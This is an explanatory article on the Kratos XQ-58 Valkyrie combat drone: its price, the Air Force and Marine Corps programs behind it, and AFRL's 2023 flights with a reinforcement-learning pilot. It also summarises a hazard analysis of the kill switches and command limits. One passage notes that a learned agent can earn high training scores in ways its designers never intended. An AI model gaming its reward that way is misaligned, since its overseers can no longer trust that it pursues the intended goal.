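# The Kratos XQ-58 Valkyrie: a low-cost combat drone and its AI pilot

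## The aircraft, its price and the Air Force programs behind it

The XQ-58 Valkyrie is a jet-powered combat drone. Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, an American company known mainly for target drones, built it for the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the US Air Force's research arm, and first flew it in March 2019. XQ-58A refers to the experimental version, and several later versions share the Valkyrie name. The aircraft first drew attention for its low price. Kratos hoped to sell it for about $2 million, no more than many single-use missiles cost, while a crewed fighter costs tens of millions. In 2023, it drew further attention when AFRL had a machine-learning pilot fly it. Since then, the Air Force has decided against it for its own drone fleet, and the Marine Corps has adopted it.

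A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes tasks from the fighter's pilot. According to Quwa's *Drone Market Intelligence*, the Air Force intended these drones to carry extra missiles and bombs, draw enemy fire as decoys, and jam radars. A fighter can carry only a limited number of missiles, and its pilot takes years to train, so even a much simpler drone is useful if it adds missiles to the formation and flies in the more exposed position. The US military now calls such drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which is also the name of the Air Force program that buys them.

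An air force that uses drones as decoys and for similar work has to expect to lose some. Drones meant for this are called "attritable", which means they are built to be reused but are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *XQ-58A Valkyrie* describes an aircraft "built at a cost that permits it to be a combat loss." Because the drone can be reused, it can cost less per flight than a missile with a lower price. If a $7 million drone were lost on one flight in ten, a rate invented here for the arithmetic, the average airframe cost would be $700,000 per flight, plus recovery and repairs, compared with $2 million for each use of a $2 million missile. Other drones are too expensive to risk lightly. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) put the value of one lost Reaper, the Air Force's standard armed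 drone, at $23.6 million.

### Size, launch and landing

The Valkyrie is 29 feet long with a 27-foot wingspan and weighs 2,500 pounds without fuel or payload, according to Kratos' data sheet, *Valkyrie* (2026). Its top speed is Mach 0.86, just under the speed of sound, and it can fly at altitudes from 50 to 45,000 feet. Kratos gives a maximum range of more than 3,000 nautical miles and an endurance of 10 hours. That range is the total distance flown, so a drone that has to return can reach a target at most half that far away.

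In the rocket-launched version, the internal bay holds 1,200 pounds, enough for four Small Diameter Bombs of about 250 pounds each, and each wing carries up to 600 pounds more. The maximum launch weight is 6,000 pounds, which leaves 3,500 for fuel and payload combined. With the bay and both wings full, the payload is 2,400 pounds, leaving 1,100 for fuel. A fully armed Valkyrie therefore has a much shorter range than the headline figure.

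The original design needs no runway. A rocket booster lifts the aircraft off a ground launcher, the jet engine takes over, and the drone later lands by parachute, with airbags to soften the impact. Forces can scatter the launchers widely, which makes them harder for an enemy to find and bomb, and Kratos has shown a concept that fits in a shipping container. But the rocket limits how much the aircraft can weigh at launch, and crews need far more time to ready a drone after a parachute landing than after a runway landing.

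Kratos has worked on both problems. It first built a trolley that carries the Valkyrie down a runway and stays behind at takeoff. Kratos says this increases fuel and payload by tens of percent, according to Trevithick (2026) in *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drones With Built-In Landing Gear Are Now In Production*, though the aircraft still lands by parachute. The newer version has its own wheels. It can take off from a runway at up to 6,500 pounds, or launch by rocket and land on a runway elsewhere, and it should be able to fly more often. But the wheels take up room in the fuselage, which halves the internal load to 600 pounds, or two bombs. Steve Fendley, who runs Kratos's drone division, told Trevithick that many customers want both, with wheels for testing and training and rockets for forward bases and missions that need the full bay.

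### From the low-cost project to Skyborg

The Valkyrie came out of Low Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology, an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) effort dating to 2014 that aimed to reverse the rising cost of each new generation of combat aircraft. AFRL planned to design drones faster with better software tools and to borrow manufacturing processes from commercial industry, according to its *XQ-58A Valkyrie demonstrator completes inaugural flight* (2019). Kratos won the contract for a strike demonstrator in July 2016, according to AIN's *First Flight for the Low-Cost 'Loyal Wingman'* (2019). The company drew on methods it already used for target drones, which have to be fast and also cheap enough to shoot down.

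The Valkyrie first flew on 5 March 2019 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The flight lasted 76 minutes, and the test team used it to check the aircraft's systems and handling, an Air Force spokesperson told Host (2019). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had planned five flights, and the second followed in June. The third, on 9 October 2019, lasted 90 minutes and met all its objectives, but strong surface winds and a fault in the temporary recovery system damaged the aircraft after it had landed, according to AFRL's *XQ-58A expands performance envelope during third test flight; aircraft damaged after landing*. A safety investigation delayed the fourth flight until January 2020.

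Earlier tests had focused on whether the Valkyrie could fly. On 9 December 2020, AFRL flew it in formation with an F-22 and an F-35, the Air Force's two most advanced fighters, according to DSIAC's *Successful attritableONE (XQ-58 Valkyrie) Return to Flight Test Enables Formation Flight* (2020). The two fighters cannot exchange data directly because they use different stealthy data links, so the Valkyrie carried a system called gatewayONE to translate messages between them. GatewayONE lost its connection shortly after takeoff. C4ISRNET's *Here's why the Valkyrie drone couldn't translate between an F-35 and F-22* (2020) reported that nine of the 18 test objectives were not met. The formation flying worked, but the communications failure was fairly serious for an aircraft meant to cooperate with others.

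On its sixth flight, in March 2021, the Valkyrie opened its weapons bay in the air for the first time and released a small drone, the ALTIUS-600. This was the first evidence that the bay worked in flight, though the drone weighed only about 27 pounds, far less than a 250-pound bomb.

By then the aircraft was part of Skyborg, an Air Force program to develop autonomy software for drones cheap enough to risk alongside crewed fighters. In July 2020 the Air Force gave contracts to Kratos, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman to compete for the work. That December it dropped Northrop and gave Kratos an order to integrate, test and deliver the Valkyrie, worth $37.7 million according to ASDNews' *Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie Successfully Completes 6th Flight* (2021). In a statement carried by Defense Advancement's *Kratos to Supply XQ-58A Valkyrie Unmanned Aircraft to USAF under Skyborg Program*,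 Fendley described Skyborg at the time as an effort to widen the use of uncrewed aircraft, "particularly with respect to Artificial Intelligence." The Air Force also flew Skyborg tests on another Kratos drone, the UTAP-22 Mako. It wanted software that could move from one airframe to another, so being in the program did not guarantee a large order for the Valkyrie.

In the worst accident, on 4 August 2026, a Valkyrie crashed after taking off from a runway at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Nobody was hurt. Kratos had paid for the flight itself, and it paused testing while it investigated. The company would not tell TWZ how the aircraft was configured (*XQ-58 Valkyrie Crashes At Dugway Proving Ground In Utah*, 2026), so it is unclear whether this was the new version with wheels. Fendley defended testing that accepts some failures in return for speed. His argument has some merit for an aircraft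 meant to be cheap to lose, but a loss in testing helps a buyer only if the company finds the cause.

### Why the Air Force bought something else

The Air Force chose other companies to build its drone wingmen. Kratos first lost to General Atomics in a side project, the Off-Board Sensing Station, a drone that would carry sensors ahead of crewed aircraft. AFRL funded designs from both companies and in 2023 continued with General Atomics alone. In April 2024, the Air Force chose two designs for the first round of its CCA program: one from General Atomics, now the YFQ-42A Dark Merlin, and one from the defense start-up Anduril, the YFQ-44A Fury.

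The Air Force had judged the Valkyrie's airframe too small for its CCA requirements. Judging by the data sheet, weight may have been a constraint. A full load leaves little weight for fuel, and any additional radar, cooling or electrical equipment has to fit within the same 3,500 pounds. A company rendering from 2024 placed two AIM-120 air-to-air missiles under the wings, where they add drag and make a stealthy aircraft easier to see on radar. Shephard's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* reported that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, spoke of around $25 million per airframe. At that price, designers could afford a more capable aircraft than the one Kratos had costed in 2016. Even with the larger budget, a Dark Merlin crashed in the California desert and General Atomics paused its trials, as FLYING's *GA-ASI’s Uncrewed Fighter Crashes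 in California, Halting Testing* reported.

### What a Valkyrie costs

The $2 million figure dates from the start of the program. Eric DeMarco, Kratos's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company had made a detailed cost estimate of the original design in 2015 and 2016 and found that it could reach that price in large quantities. Kratos's targets were $4 million per aircraft at 50 a year and possibly under $2 million at more than 100 a year. Later figures came with conditions. DeMarco gave the 2023 price on an earnings call covered in TWZ's *Marine XQ-58 Valkyries Will Be Electronic Warfare Platforms For F-35*, and the 2024 prices in a statement to TWZ for *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drone Family Has Grown To Five Variants*.

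| Date | Price per aircraft | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | about $2 million | original design, large quantities |
| May 2023 | about $6.5 million | general unit price |
| 2024 | about $5.5 million | version then in production, with test, launch and support equipment |
| 2024 | about $4 million | estimate for an order of 100 of a newer version |
| November 2026 | $6–8 million | depends on configuration; without full mission equipment |

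DeMarco blamed the rise on design changes and on inflation in nearly every input. General inflation explains only a small part of it. US consumer prices have risen by more than a third since 2016, which would take $2 million to less than $3 million. Changes to the aircraft and low production must account for much of the rest. Kratos expected to have 15 to 20 Valkyries ready to deliver in 2026, according to Trimble's *Kratos Set To Deliver 15-20 Valkyrie Aircraft In 2026*, and hopes to reach 40 a year by 2028. Even that is below the production rate Kratos once gave for the $4 million price. Low prices depended on big orders, and the Air Force, the customer most likely to place them, chose other aircraft.

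The newest price, $6 million to $8 million, comes from Kratos's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, as reported in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026). DeMarco gave that price for a basic aircraft as it leaves the production line. According to *Kratos Valkyrie*, an article in the Greek aviation magazine *Ptisi* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), additional sensors, communications equipment, autonomy software and other operational gear cost extra, and Kratos has published no price for a fully equipped Valkyrie. The 2024 price of $5.5 million included launch and support equipment, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

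Robert Winkler, a Kratos vice president, said in 2022 that military aircraft cost about $2,500 per pound. At $6–8 million and a launch weight of 6,000 pounds, the Valkyrie costs between $1,000 and $1,330 per pound. That is still cheap, even allowing for the missing equipment, but it is three to four times the price per pound at the original $2 million target.

The Valkyrie's price is usually compared with the F-35's. Recent production lots of the F-35A have come in at roughly $80–100 million per aircraft, depending on the lot and on whether the engine is counted. At a round price of $90 million, one F-35A costs about as much as 11 Valkyries at $8 million each, or 15 at $6 million. This comparison makes the drone look cheaper than it is, because the F-35 price includes a radar and other sensors, while the Valkyrie price leaves out much of the equipment it would need in combat. If that equipment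 added $4 million to an $8 million Valkyrie, the same money would buy only seven. Neither price covers weapons, and the drones also need launchers, recovery crews, spare parts and people to plan their missions. Eleven Valkyries also can't do an F-35's job, because they are subsonic and, as loyal wingmen, need a crewed fighter to work with. The Air Force therefore has to decide how many drones to buy for each fighter it already plans to have.

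Autonomy software is one of the extras, and the term covers several kinds of program. An autopilot keeps the aircraft on a heading, altitude or series of waypoints that a person has set, by measuring the error and moving the controls to reduce it. Scripted autonomy also makes choices, but it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as turning right and descending if a radar locks on from the left. Anyone can read the rules, but the rules may fail in a situation nobody thought of. A learned agent gets its behavior from training. In reinforcement learning, the agent (usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns readings of the situation into actions) begins by acting mostly at random in a simulator. A scoring program adds points for results such as closing on a target and subtracts them for leaving the permitted airspace or hitting the ground. After each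 batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the agent is more likely to repeat actions that led to high totals. Because the total includes points earned later, the agent can learn to give up speed now for a better position in half a minute. The algorithms that AFRL flew on the Valkyrie in 2023 had first gone through millions of simulated runs, according to Shephard's *US Air Force XQ-58A Valkyrie completes AI-powered test flight*. Nobody writes down the resulting tactics, so engineers have to test the agent to find out what it will do, and it can earn a high score in ways its designers never intended.

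## The flights with a machine-learning pilot

An AFRL team called Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) developed the agents that flew the Valkyrie. It wanted an AI autopilot that could fly and navigate, gather intelligence, and fight beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see. AACO first trained agents in a simulator, then flew them on a modified F-16 with a human pilot aboard, ran them with the Valkyrie's hardware on the ground, and finally let them fly the drone.

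### Training and the modified F-16

AACO trained the agents in AFSIM, the Air Force's software for simulating military missions. The simulated runs totaled millions of hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). A million hours is 114 years, so the team must have run many simulations at once or faster than real time. Training in real aircraft would have been far too expensive. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, put an F-16 flight hour at tens of thousands of dollars in a video quoted in TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat 'Challenge Problem' While Under AI Control*. Even at $10,000 an hour, a million hours would cost $10 billion.

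The next stage used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Since an upgrade in 2022, AI agents have been able to fly it too. In a typical flight, as described in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using*, a safety pilot in the back seat brings the jet to the right altitude and speed. The person in front then loads an agent from a tablet and hands over control by pressing a button. The safety pilot can take the aircraft back at any moment. According to The Air Current, a computer also monitors more than 200 limits, and the normal F-16 controls take over if the jet exceeds one. With this protection, AACO could change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

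In December 2022, AACO shared the X-62A with a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 test flights, and FlightGlobal reported that the two programs' agents controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours. DARPA's agents practiced close-range dogfighting, while AACO's fought a single simulated opponent beyond visual range. AFRL's announcement included only those fights, but Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, told Breaking Defense that his team had flown roughly six sorties, mostly basic flying and navigation, with some simulated fights. AACO's agents had flown 10 sorties on the X-62A by the time they moved to the Valkyrie.

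The simulated enemy was easier to handle than a real one because the agent did not have to find it. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that agents on the X-62A receive the opponent's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. A real aircraft must work out the same information from sensors that can produce megabits of data per second. Radar readings can be ambiguous, and an infrared camera can lose a target that does not stand out against the sky. Search was writing mainly about DARPA's flights, but AACO's enemy was also virtual. Much of the difficulty of fighting beyond visual range is knowing where the other aircraft is, so these fights tested the agent's maneuvering much more than its ability to fight.

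### What the agent reads and controls

Before the first flight, AACO ran hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which engineers connect an aircraft's real equipment to a simulator. The simulator sends the equipment artificial readings, and it responds as it would in flight, so engineers can find timing and communication faults on the ground. The Valkyrie needed this step because separate programs had developed the aircraft and the agents.

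The clearest public description of the combined system is *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a set of slides by Ryan Bowers and John Thomas. Bowers was a test engineer with the 40th Flight Test Squadron, which flew the drone at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Thomas studies system safety at MIT. According to the slides, the agent reads the drone's state, the safety limits in force, and information about "external entities", which would include other aircraft. It then commands how fast to roll, how many g to pull, and how much throttle to use. To turn left, for example, it can roll left, pull more g to bend the flight path, and add throttle to keep up speed.

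The Valkyrie's flight computer converts these commands into movements of the control surfaces. The agent therefore does roughly what a pilot does with a stick and throttle, and depends on conventional software to keep the aircraft stable. The commands listed in the slides do not include releasing a weapon.

### The hazard analysis before the first flight

The Valkyrie has no room for a safety pilot, so the test team used other protections. AACO had trained the agent to stay within the drone's limits. The flight computer kept the agent's commands within a set range and disabled the agent if the aircraft went outside its speed or altitude limits. The agent also had its own check that would switch it off. A remote pilot on the ground could disable the agent at any time and had instructions to do so if the drone broke a limit.

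Bowers and Thomas looked for gaps in these protections using System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods often examine how each part of a system might fail. STPA also covers the interactions between parts, including the people and organizations involved, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains. This matters because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended.

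The analyst first draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst then asks when it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it at all, give it at the wrong time, or hold it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why a person or program might make that mistake, given the information available.

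For the Valkyrie, this took 11 days over three sessions, after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews. The team treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time." They did not need to understand the neural network, because they were assessing whether the protections around it could handle whatever it did.

One of the most serious hazards was confusion over who was flying. During a sortie, control could pass between the remote pilot, an ordinary autopilot and the agent. The remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but that did not always mean the agent was in control. As an invented example, suppose the pilot has turned on autonomy mode, the agent has not yet taken control, and the drone is approaching the edge of the test range. The pilot might see that autonomy mode is on, expect the agent to turn, and fail to intervene. Nothing has broken and the display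 is accurate, but nobody is steering the aircraft away from the boundary. Bowers and Thomas recommended giving the remote pilot an unambiguous signal of the agent's status. A summary of their conference paper, in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, calls this group of scenarios "potentially catastrophic."

The analysis also found a weakness in the limits on the agent's commands. The flight computer checked each command separately, so it would allow a hard roll and a hard pull at the same time, even though aircraft can generally withstand less g while rolling. The checks also did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could swing the drone back and forth in growing oscillations without any single command breaking a limit.

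The automatic shut-off was also hard to test. Testers would normally want to set an artificially high altitude floor, fly through it, and check that the shut-off worked. But they could not easily change the Valkyrie's limits, so they could test the shut-off only by flying to the real ones. The team needed a new mechanism to keep the drone within the speeds and altitudes cleared for the test. Even the scripted maneuver for handing control back to a human, which leveled the drone and steadied its speed, created new risks.

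Bowers and Thomas judged the protections "effective but imperfect." The drone's design was already settled, so some problems got only partial fixes or extra test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommended doing the analysis during design next time. Bowers was the lead engineer on the tests, which gives his criticisms particular weight.

### The two flights of 2023

On 25 July 2023, AACO's agents flew a Valkyrie for the first time. The three-hour sortie took place over Eglin's offshore ranges in the Gulf of Mexico, with a crewed F-15E from the 40th Flight Test Squadron alongside. Bowers and Thomas describe it as the first time machine-learning agents had flown a drone in Group 5, the Pentagon's category for the largest drones. The agents probably did not fly for the full three hours, since people and the ordinary autopilot also took turns flying. AFRL did not publish how much of the flight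 the agents controlled.

AFRL's announcement of the flight quoted Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who said that the agent had solved a "tactically relevant" challenge problem. TWZ noted that the Air Force gave no details of the tasks. A later release from Eglin, King's *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing*, describes a more routine flight that demonstrated standard flying and navigation tasks and the safety guardrails. The two accounts could both be accurate if, for example, the problem was to navigate around a restricted area. But Lipton's New York Times report, *A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat* (2023), supports the more routine account. It describes Major Ross Elder flying his F-15 within 1,000 feet of the Valkyrie that month and watching it reach assigned speeds and altitudes. The July flight was an important engineering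 test, but there is little public evidence that it involved combat tactics.

Lipton names several people who could shut down the agent during these tests: Elder, the team manager in the Eglin control tower, and a flight test engineer, Captain Abraham Eaton. If any of them did so, the basic autopilot would keep flying the drone. Elder had no direct way to communicate with the Valkyrie, and the slides show the chase pilot linked to the rest of the team by voice, so he probably had to ask for a shutdown over the radio. This would have been slower than on the X-62A, where the safety pilot is in the aircraft and can feel what it is doing.

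The second flight, on 22 August, moved on to air combat. A real drone flew with a chase crew, but the opponents, mission systems and weapons were simulated. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning flew the drone. The 40th Flight Test Squadron again ran the test, with support from AFRL and Kratos. The Air Force did not immediately answer questions about which weapons and opponents it had simulated, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Valkyrie drone flight test focused on AI-enabled air combat*. It also did not say who won, or whether the agent decided when to fire.

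Lipton's article appeared five days after this flight but still described a fight against a simulated enemy as planned for later in the year. In that test, the Valkyrie was to chase and destroy its target using its own strategy. Either the reporting was slightly out of date or the August flight was a more limited exercise.

### Unexpected rolls and the limits of simulation

In the best-known story from the early tests, a Valkyrie began to roll repeatedly. Elder at first thought something had gone wrong, according to Lipton. He was told that the software had found that rolling continuously gave it a clearer picture from its infrared sensors. The maneuver would have been miserable for a human pilot, but the team later concluded that it had improved the mission's result. Lipton does not say when this happened.

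A training score that rewarded a better view of the target and did not penalize rolling could produce this behavior. Lipton describes the early software as "deterministic" and says it largely followed scripts from its training, but a program that always responds to the same readings in the same way can still surprise its engineers. In January 2024, Hamilton said that crews had to give the drone some space because it might maneuver differently from a human (Demarest, 2024, *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet*). He saw this as an advantage, since current human methods may not be the best.

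The rolls may have been a useful discovery, but the public account has too little detail to confirm it. The Air Force has not published the flight data, and Bowers and Thomas warn that machine-learning agents can be hard to explain. It is also unclear whether the infrared sensor was real. The August flight used simulated mission systems, and if the rolls happened in a similar test, the clearer picture may have existed only in the sensor model. It would take a test with a working sensor to distinguish a real advantage from a flaw in the simulator.

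Engineers call the wider difficulty the "sim to real" problem. A simulator only approximates how an engine responds, how air moves over a wing, and how long a command takes to reach the controls. An agent that has practiced for millions of hours may depend on details that the simulator gets slightly wrong. Elder watched for differences between the Valkyrie's flight and the team's earlier simulations. DARPA's program manager reported some differences on the X-62A in 2022, but no major problems. AFRL has not published a similar comparison for the Valkyrie.

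### Tests since 2023

In July 2025, AFRL announced a test much closer to the loyal wingman idea. The pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries in an air combat training scenario at Eglin, according to Hodges (2025), in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. AFRL called the drones "semi-autonomous", a term that could cover anything from following waypoints to choosing tactics.

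Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Fighters Control Semi-Autonomous Drones in 'Crucial' Test* pointed out that AFRL did not explain how the pilots controlled the drones or what maneuvers they flew. The control method matters because the F-16C has only one person aboard, while the F-15E also has a weapons officer who could manage the drones. The U.S. Air Force's *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming* adds only that the 40th Flight Test Squadron carried out the test in simulated combat. Neither announcement mentions AACO or a learned agent, so the drones may have been running scripted software.

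The Valkyrie flights publicized in 2026 do not fill the gap. According to a Kratos press release in Seapower Magazine, *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight C2 in Flight at Test Range* (2026), a Marine Corps operator controlled one over a long-range data link in April, and the drone returned to its recovery point autonomously. An ordinary autopilot can fly such a return. D'Urso (2026) reported in *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time* that Airbus flew a Valkyrie in Europe in September but left tests with its own mission software for later flights.

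The more advanced public tests of AI pilots have instead used F-16s. In a series that ended in April 2026, an agent built by Lockheed Martin flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor and locked onto the target itself, which people had done in the X-62A's 2024 dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying another modified F-16 at Eglin, converted from the ordinary fleet. The X-62A intercepts used a real target and sensor, which the Valkyrie's August 2023 flight lacked, but they involved a different agent and aircraft, with a safety pilot in the back seat.

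### How strong the evidence is

The 2023 flights showed that a neural network trained mostly in simulation could control a real combat drone. They also showed that AFRL could move its agents from an F-16 to a much smaller aircraft that another program had developed. However, two flights provide very little evidence about reliability. If each flight has the same independent chance *p* of a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* after *n* clean flights (those without a serious failure) is the solution to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. That limit is 78% for two flights, and 22% if the 10 earlier X-62A sorties are included and assumed to have been clean too. It would take about 300 clean flights to show that the failure rate was below 1%.

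The tests provide even less evidence about combat. The known opponents were simulated, as were the weapons, so nobody has publicly shown a learned agent on a Valkyrie finding a real aircraft that was trying to hide from it or jam its sensors. Eaton, the flight test engineer, asked how anyone should grade an AI agent and doubted that a human scale was right. The Air Force has not published grades on any scale. Useful measures would include how often the agent won, how often the safety system switched it off, and how it compared with a human pilot or a scripted program on the same task. Without the comparison with a scripted program, it is impossible to tell whether machine learning made the Valkyrie better at fighting than written rules would have.

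## Adoption by the US Marine Corps and the German version

The Marine Corps wanted a drone that could fly ahead of its F-35s and help them get past enemy air defenses. It was first interested in using the drone for electronic warfare, which includes finding enemy radars by their signals and jamming them. A radar detects an aircraft by sending out pulses and picking up their echoes, and a simple jammer drowns out the echoes with radio noise. The jamming power that reaches the radar falls with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples it. A small drone that flies close can therefore jam a radar as well as a much more powerful jammer farther back, and the Marines would rather lose the drone than a pilot.

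The Marines also wanted to fly the Valkyrie from rough, remote bases. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps requests more funding for collaborative combat aircraft development* (2025) quotes their budget documents, which describe small forces operating from "austere" airfields in places such as the western Pacific, where the likely opponent is China. Long runways there would be scarce and easy to bomb. The Marines' F-35B can take off from a short strip and land vertically, and the original Valkyrie needed no runway because it launched with rockets and landed by parachute.

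### The first test flights

The Marines ordered two Valkyries in December 2022 and first flew one on 3 October 2023 at Eglin, where AFRL had tested its AI pilot that summer. The 40th Flight Test Squadron supported both programs. *Marine Corps XQ-58A Valkyrie completes first flight* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2023) documents its support for the October flight. The Marine flights were part of an experiment called the Penetrating Affordable Autonomous Collaborative Killer – Portfolio (PAACK-P), which the Pentagon paid for from a fund for trying out new equipment.

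On the second flight, in February 2024, the drone flew with two Air Force F-35As. (Official photo captions date this flight to February 2023, before the first one, which must be a typing error.) The Marines planned six flights in all, partly to test "autonomous electronic support" for aircraft such as the F-35B, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps XQ-58A Valkyrie completes second successful flight*. In military usage, electronic support means detecting and locating an enemy's transmissions, which a drone can do without revealing its own position. Jamming, a form of electronic attack, does reveal it.

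In 2024 the Marines also added Link 16, a radio network that many US and allied aircraft share. It let the Valkyrie exchange tactical information without the kind of translator that had failed in AFRL's 2020 formation flight. The Marines were preparing the drone for Emerald Flag, a large exercise where they hoped to demonstrate "cooperative kill chain closure", according to The Aviationist's *Northrop Grumman, Kratos to Develop XQ-58 Valkyrie as CCA for the USMC* (2026). This means that crewed and uncrewed aircraft would share the steps between finding a target and striking it. The Marines made that statement before the exercise, so it doesn't show whether the demonstration succeeded.

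Colonel Scott Shadforth, a Marine program manager, later counted four PAACK-P flights, the last in fall 2024 (Newdick, 2026, *First USMC MQ-58 Valkyrie CCA Drones To Arrive In 2029*). The Marine commandant, General Eric Smith, told senators in June 2025 that recent tests had "validated" the drone's ability to conduct electronic warfare, carry out autonomous tasks and support attacks on air defenses. He gave no figures, such as how much the jamming shortened a radar's range. Four flights could show that the equipment worked on the aircraft, but they could hardly establish how it would perform against a defended target.

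### From experiment to program

In 2025 the Marines turned the experiment into a program with its own funding, called the Marine Air-Ground Task Force Uncrewed Expeditionary Tactical Aircraft, or MUX TACAIR. They requested $58 million for it in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop reported that nearly $20 million was for developing the aircraft, about $15 million was for its mission systems, and the rest was for engineering, control equipment and support. The Air Force requested $807 million for its own CCA program that year, about 14 times as much.

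The Marines plan to start with a basic but usable drone and add better electronic warfare equipment, computers and data links in stages. They also intend to share control standards and mission systems with the Air Force and Navy where they can, which should reduce duplicate spending.

### The January 2026 contract

On 8 January 2026, Northrop Grumman announced that it and Kratos had won the MUX TACAIR contract. The contract is initially worth $231.5 million over 24 months, according to a Northrop vice president cited in Breaking Defense's *Northrop, Kratos team picked for Marine Corps drone wingmen*. It was the only award in the program, though the other bidders are not publicly known.

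Northrop is the prime contractor, responsible to the Marines for the whole system. It supplies the Prism autonomy software and a "mission kit" of sensors and other equipment. Kratos, a subcontractor, will build the aircraft in Oklahoma City. Breaking Defense called this division of work "somewhat unusual", since the aircraft's maker more often leads. The companies said that integrating the equipment was a large enough part of the job for Northrop to lead. That fits the Marines' priorities, because a jamming drone depends heavily on its electronics.

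Northrop has disclosed little about the kit. According to a spokesperson cited in *USMC XQ-58 Valkyrie Development Makes Leap Forward With New Contract (Updated)* (Trevithick, 2026), it is a set of sensors, some made by Northrop and some by other companies, that covers several functions and frequency bands. Northrop Grumman (2026) also claimed that the kit could produce "kinetic and non-kinetic effects", which would cover both weapons and jamming. In the same press release, the company advertised "more than 20 successful flight demonstrations", a figure that comes only from the companies. The Marines had made four PAACK-P flights by then, so the total must include others, perhaps the Air Force's Valkyrie tests or flights of Northrop's equipment on other aircraft.

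The contract is an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most of the Pentagon's normal purchasing rules. The military uses these agreements mainly for prototypes, because the two sides can negotiate terms more freely and start sooner. Northrop and Kratos answered a request for white papers (short proposals) sent through a consortium of naval aviation suppliers. If a company wins such an agreement in a competition and completes the prototype, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without holding another competition. That makes the award more valuable to Kratos than its size suggests, but the Marines do not have to go on to production.

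The $231.5 million award covers development and does not buy an operational fleet. Shadforth said in April that the Marines had "not entered into a specific acquisition-type construct yet" beyond the prototypes. The companies have not announced how many aircraft the award includes, but the full amount would pay for 28 basic Valkyries at $8 million each. The award averages about $116 million a year, twice the fiscal 2026 request, so much of the money would have to come from other budgets.

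### A version with wheels

The Marines chose a version of the Valkyrie with built-in landing gear, although they are interested in operating without runways. Shadforth said they wanted to reuse the aircraft "at a higher rate" than parachute landings allow. This version still needs a runway to land, even after a rocket launch.

This leaves a mismatch with the F-35B. Shadforth said the Marines would always be interested in aircraft that did not need "7,000-, 8,000-, 9,000-, or 10,000-foot paved runways", and that they had not decided how the drones would work with fighters that use short strips. They have discussed later stages of the program with General Atomics, Anduril and others. According to Aviation Week's *Spending Docs Identify Anduril Role In Marine Corps CCA*, Anduril is already helping to develop the Marines' drone wingman. The Valkyrie may therefore be the first of several types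 the Marines buy.

The Marine version is often called the MQ-58B, with M for multi-mission replacing X for experimental. Kratos used that name for a version equipped for electronic attack, and Newdick notes that it is unclear how official the MQ-58 designation is.

### Prism

Northrop's Prism software is separate from the AFRL agent that flew the Valkyrie in 2023. Northrop developed it as a base to which other companies can add programs. Prism handles ordinary flying and safety, while partners' programs handle tasks such as navigation or coordination with other aircraft, according to Army Recognition. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that any company can supply a program that meets common technical standards.

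For example, suppose a jamming program needs a better angle on a radar. It could send Prism a request to move the drone ten miles north, and Prism would fly it there within the limits on speed, altitude and airspace. If the enemy introduced a new radar, the Marines could replace the jamming program without rewriting the software that keeps the drone in the air.

Northrop has tested Prism on the Model 437 Vanguard, a small jet built by its subsidiary Scaled Composites. The Vanguard has a cockpit, and TWZ reported that a safety pilot who could override the software would be aboard for early tests. The eighth test was a three-hour flight over Mojave, California, on 15 April 2026. The pilot climbed to altitude and handed control to Prism. The aircraft then switched between Prism and programs from two other companies, Applied Intuition and Accelint, according to Janes (2026). A March test had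 included software from Shield AI. The companies told Breaking Defense (2026) that the programs traded control "seamlessly."

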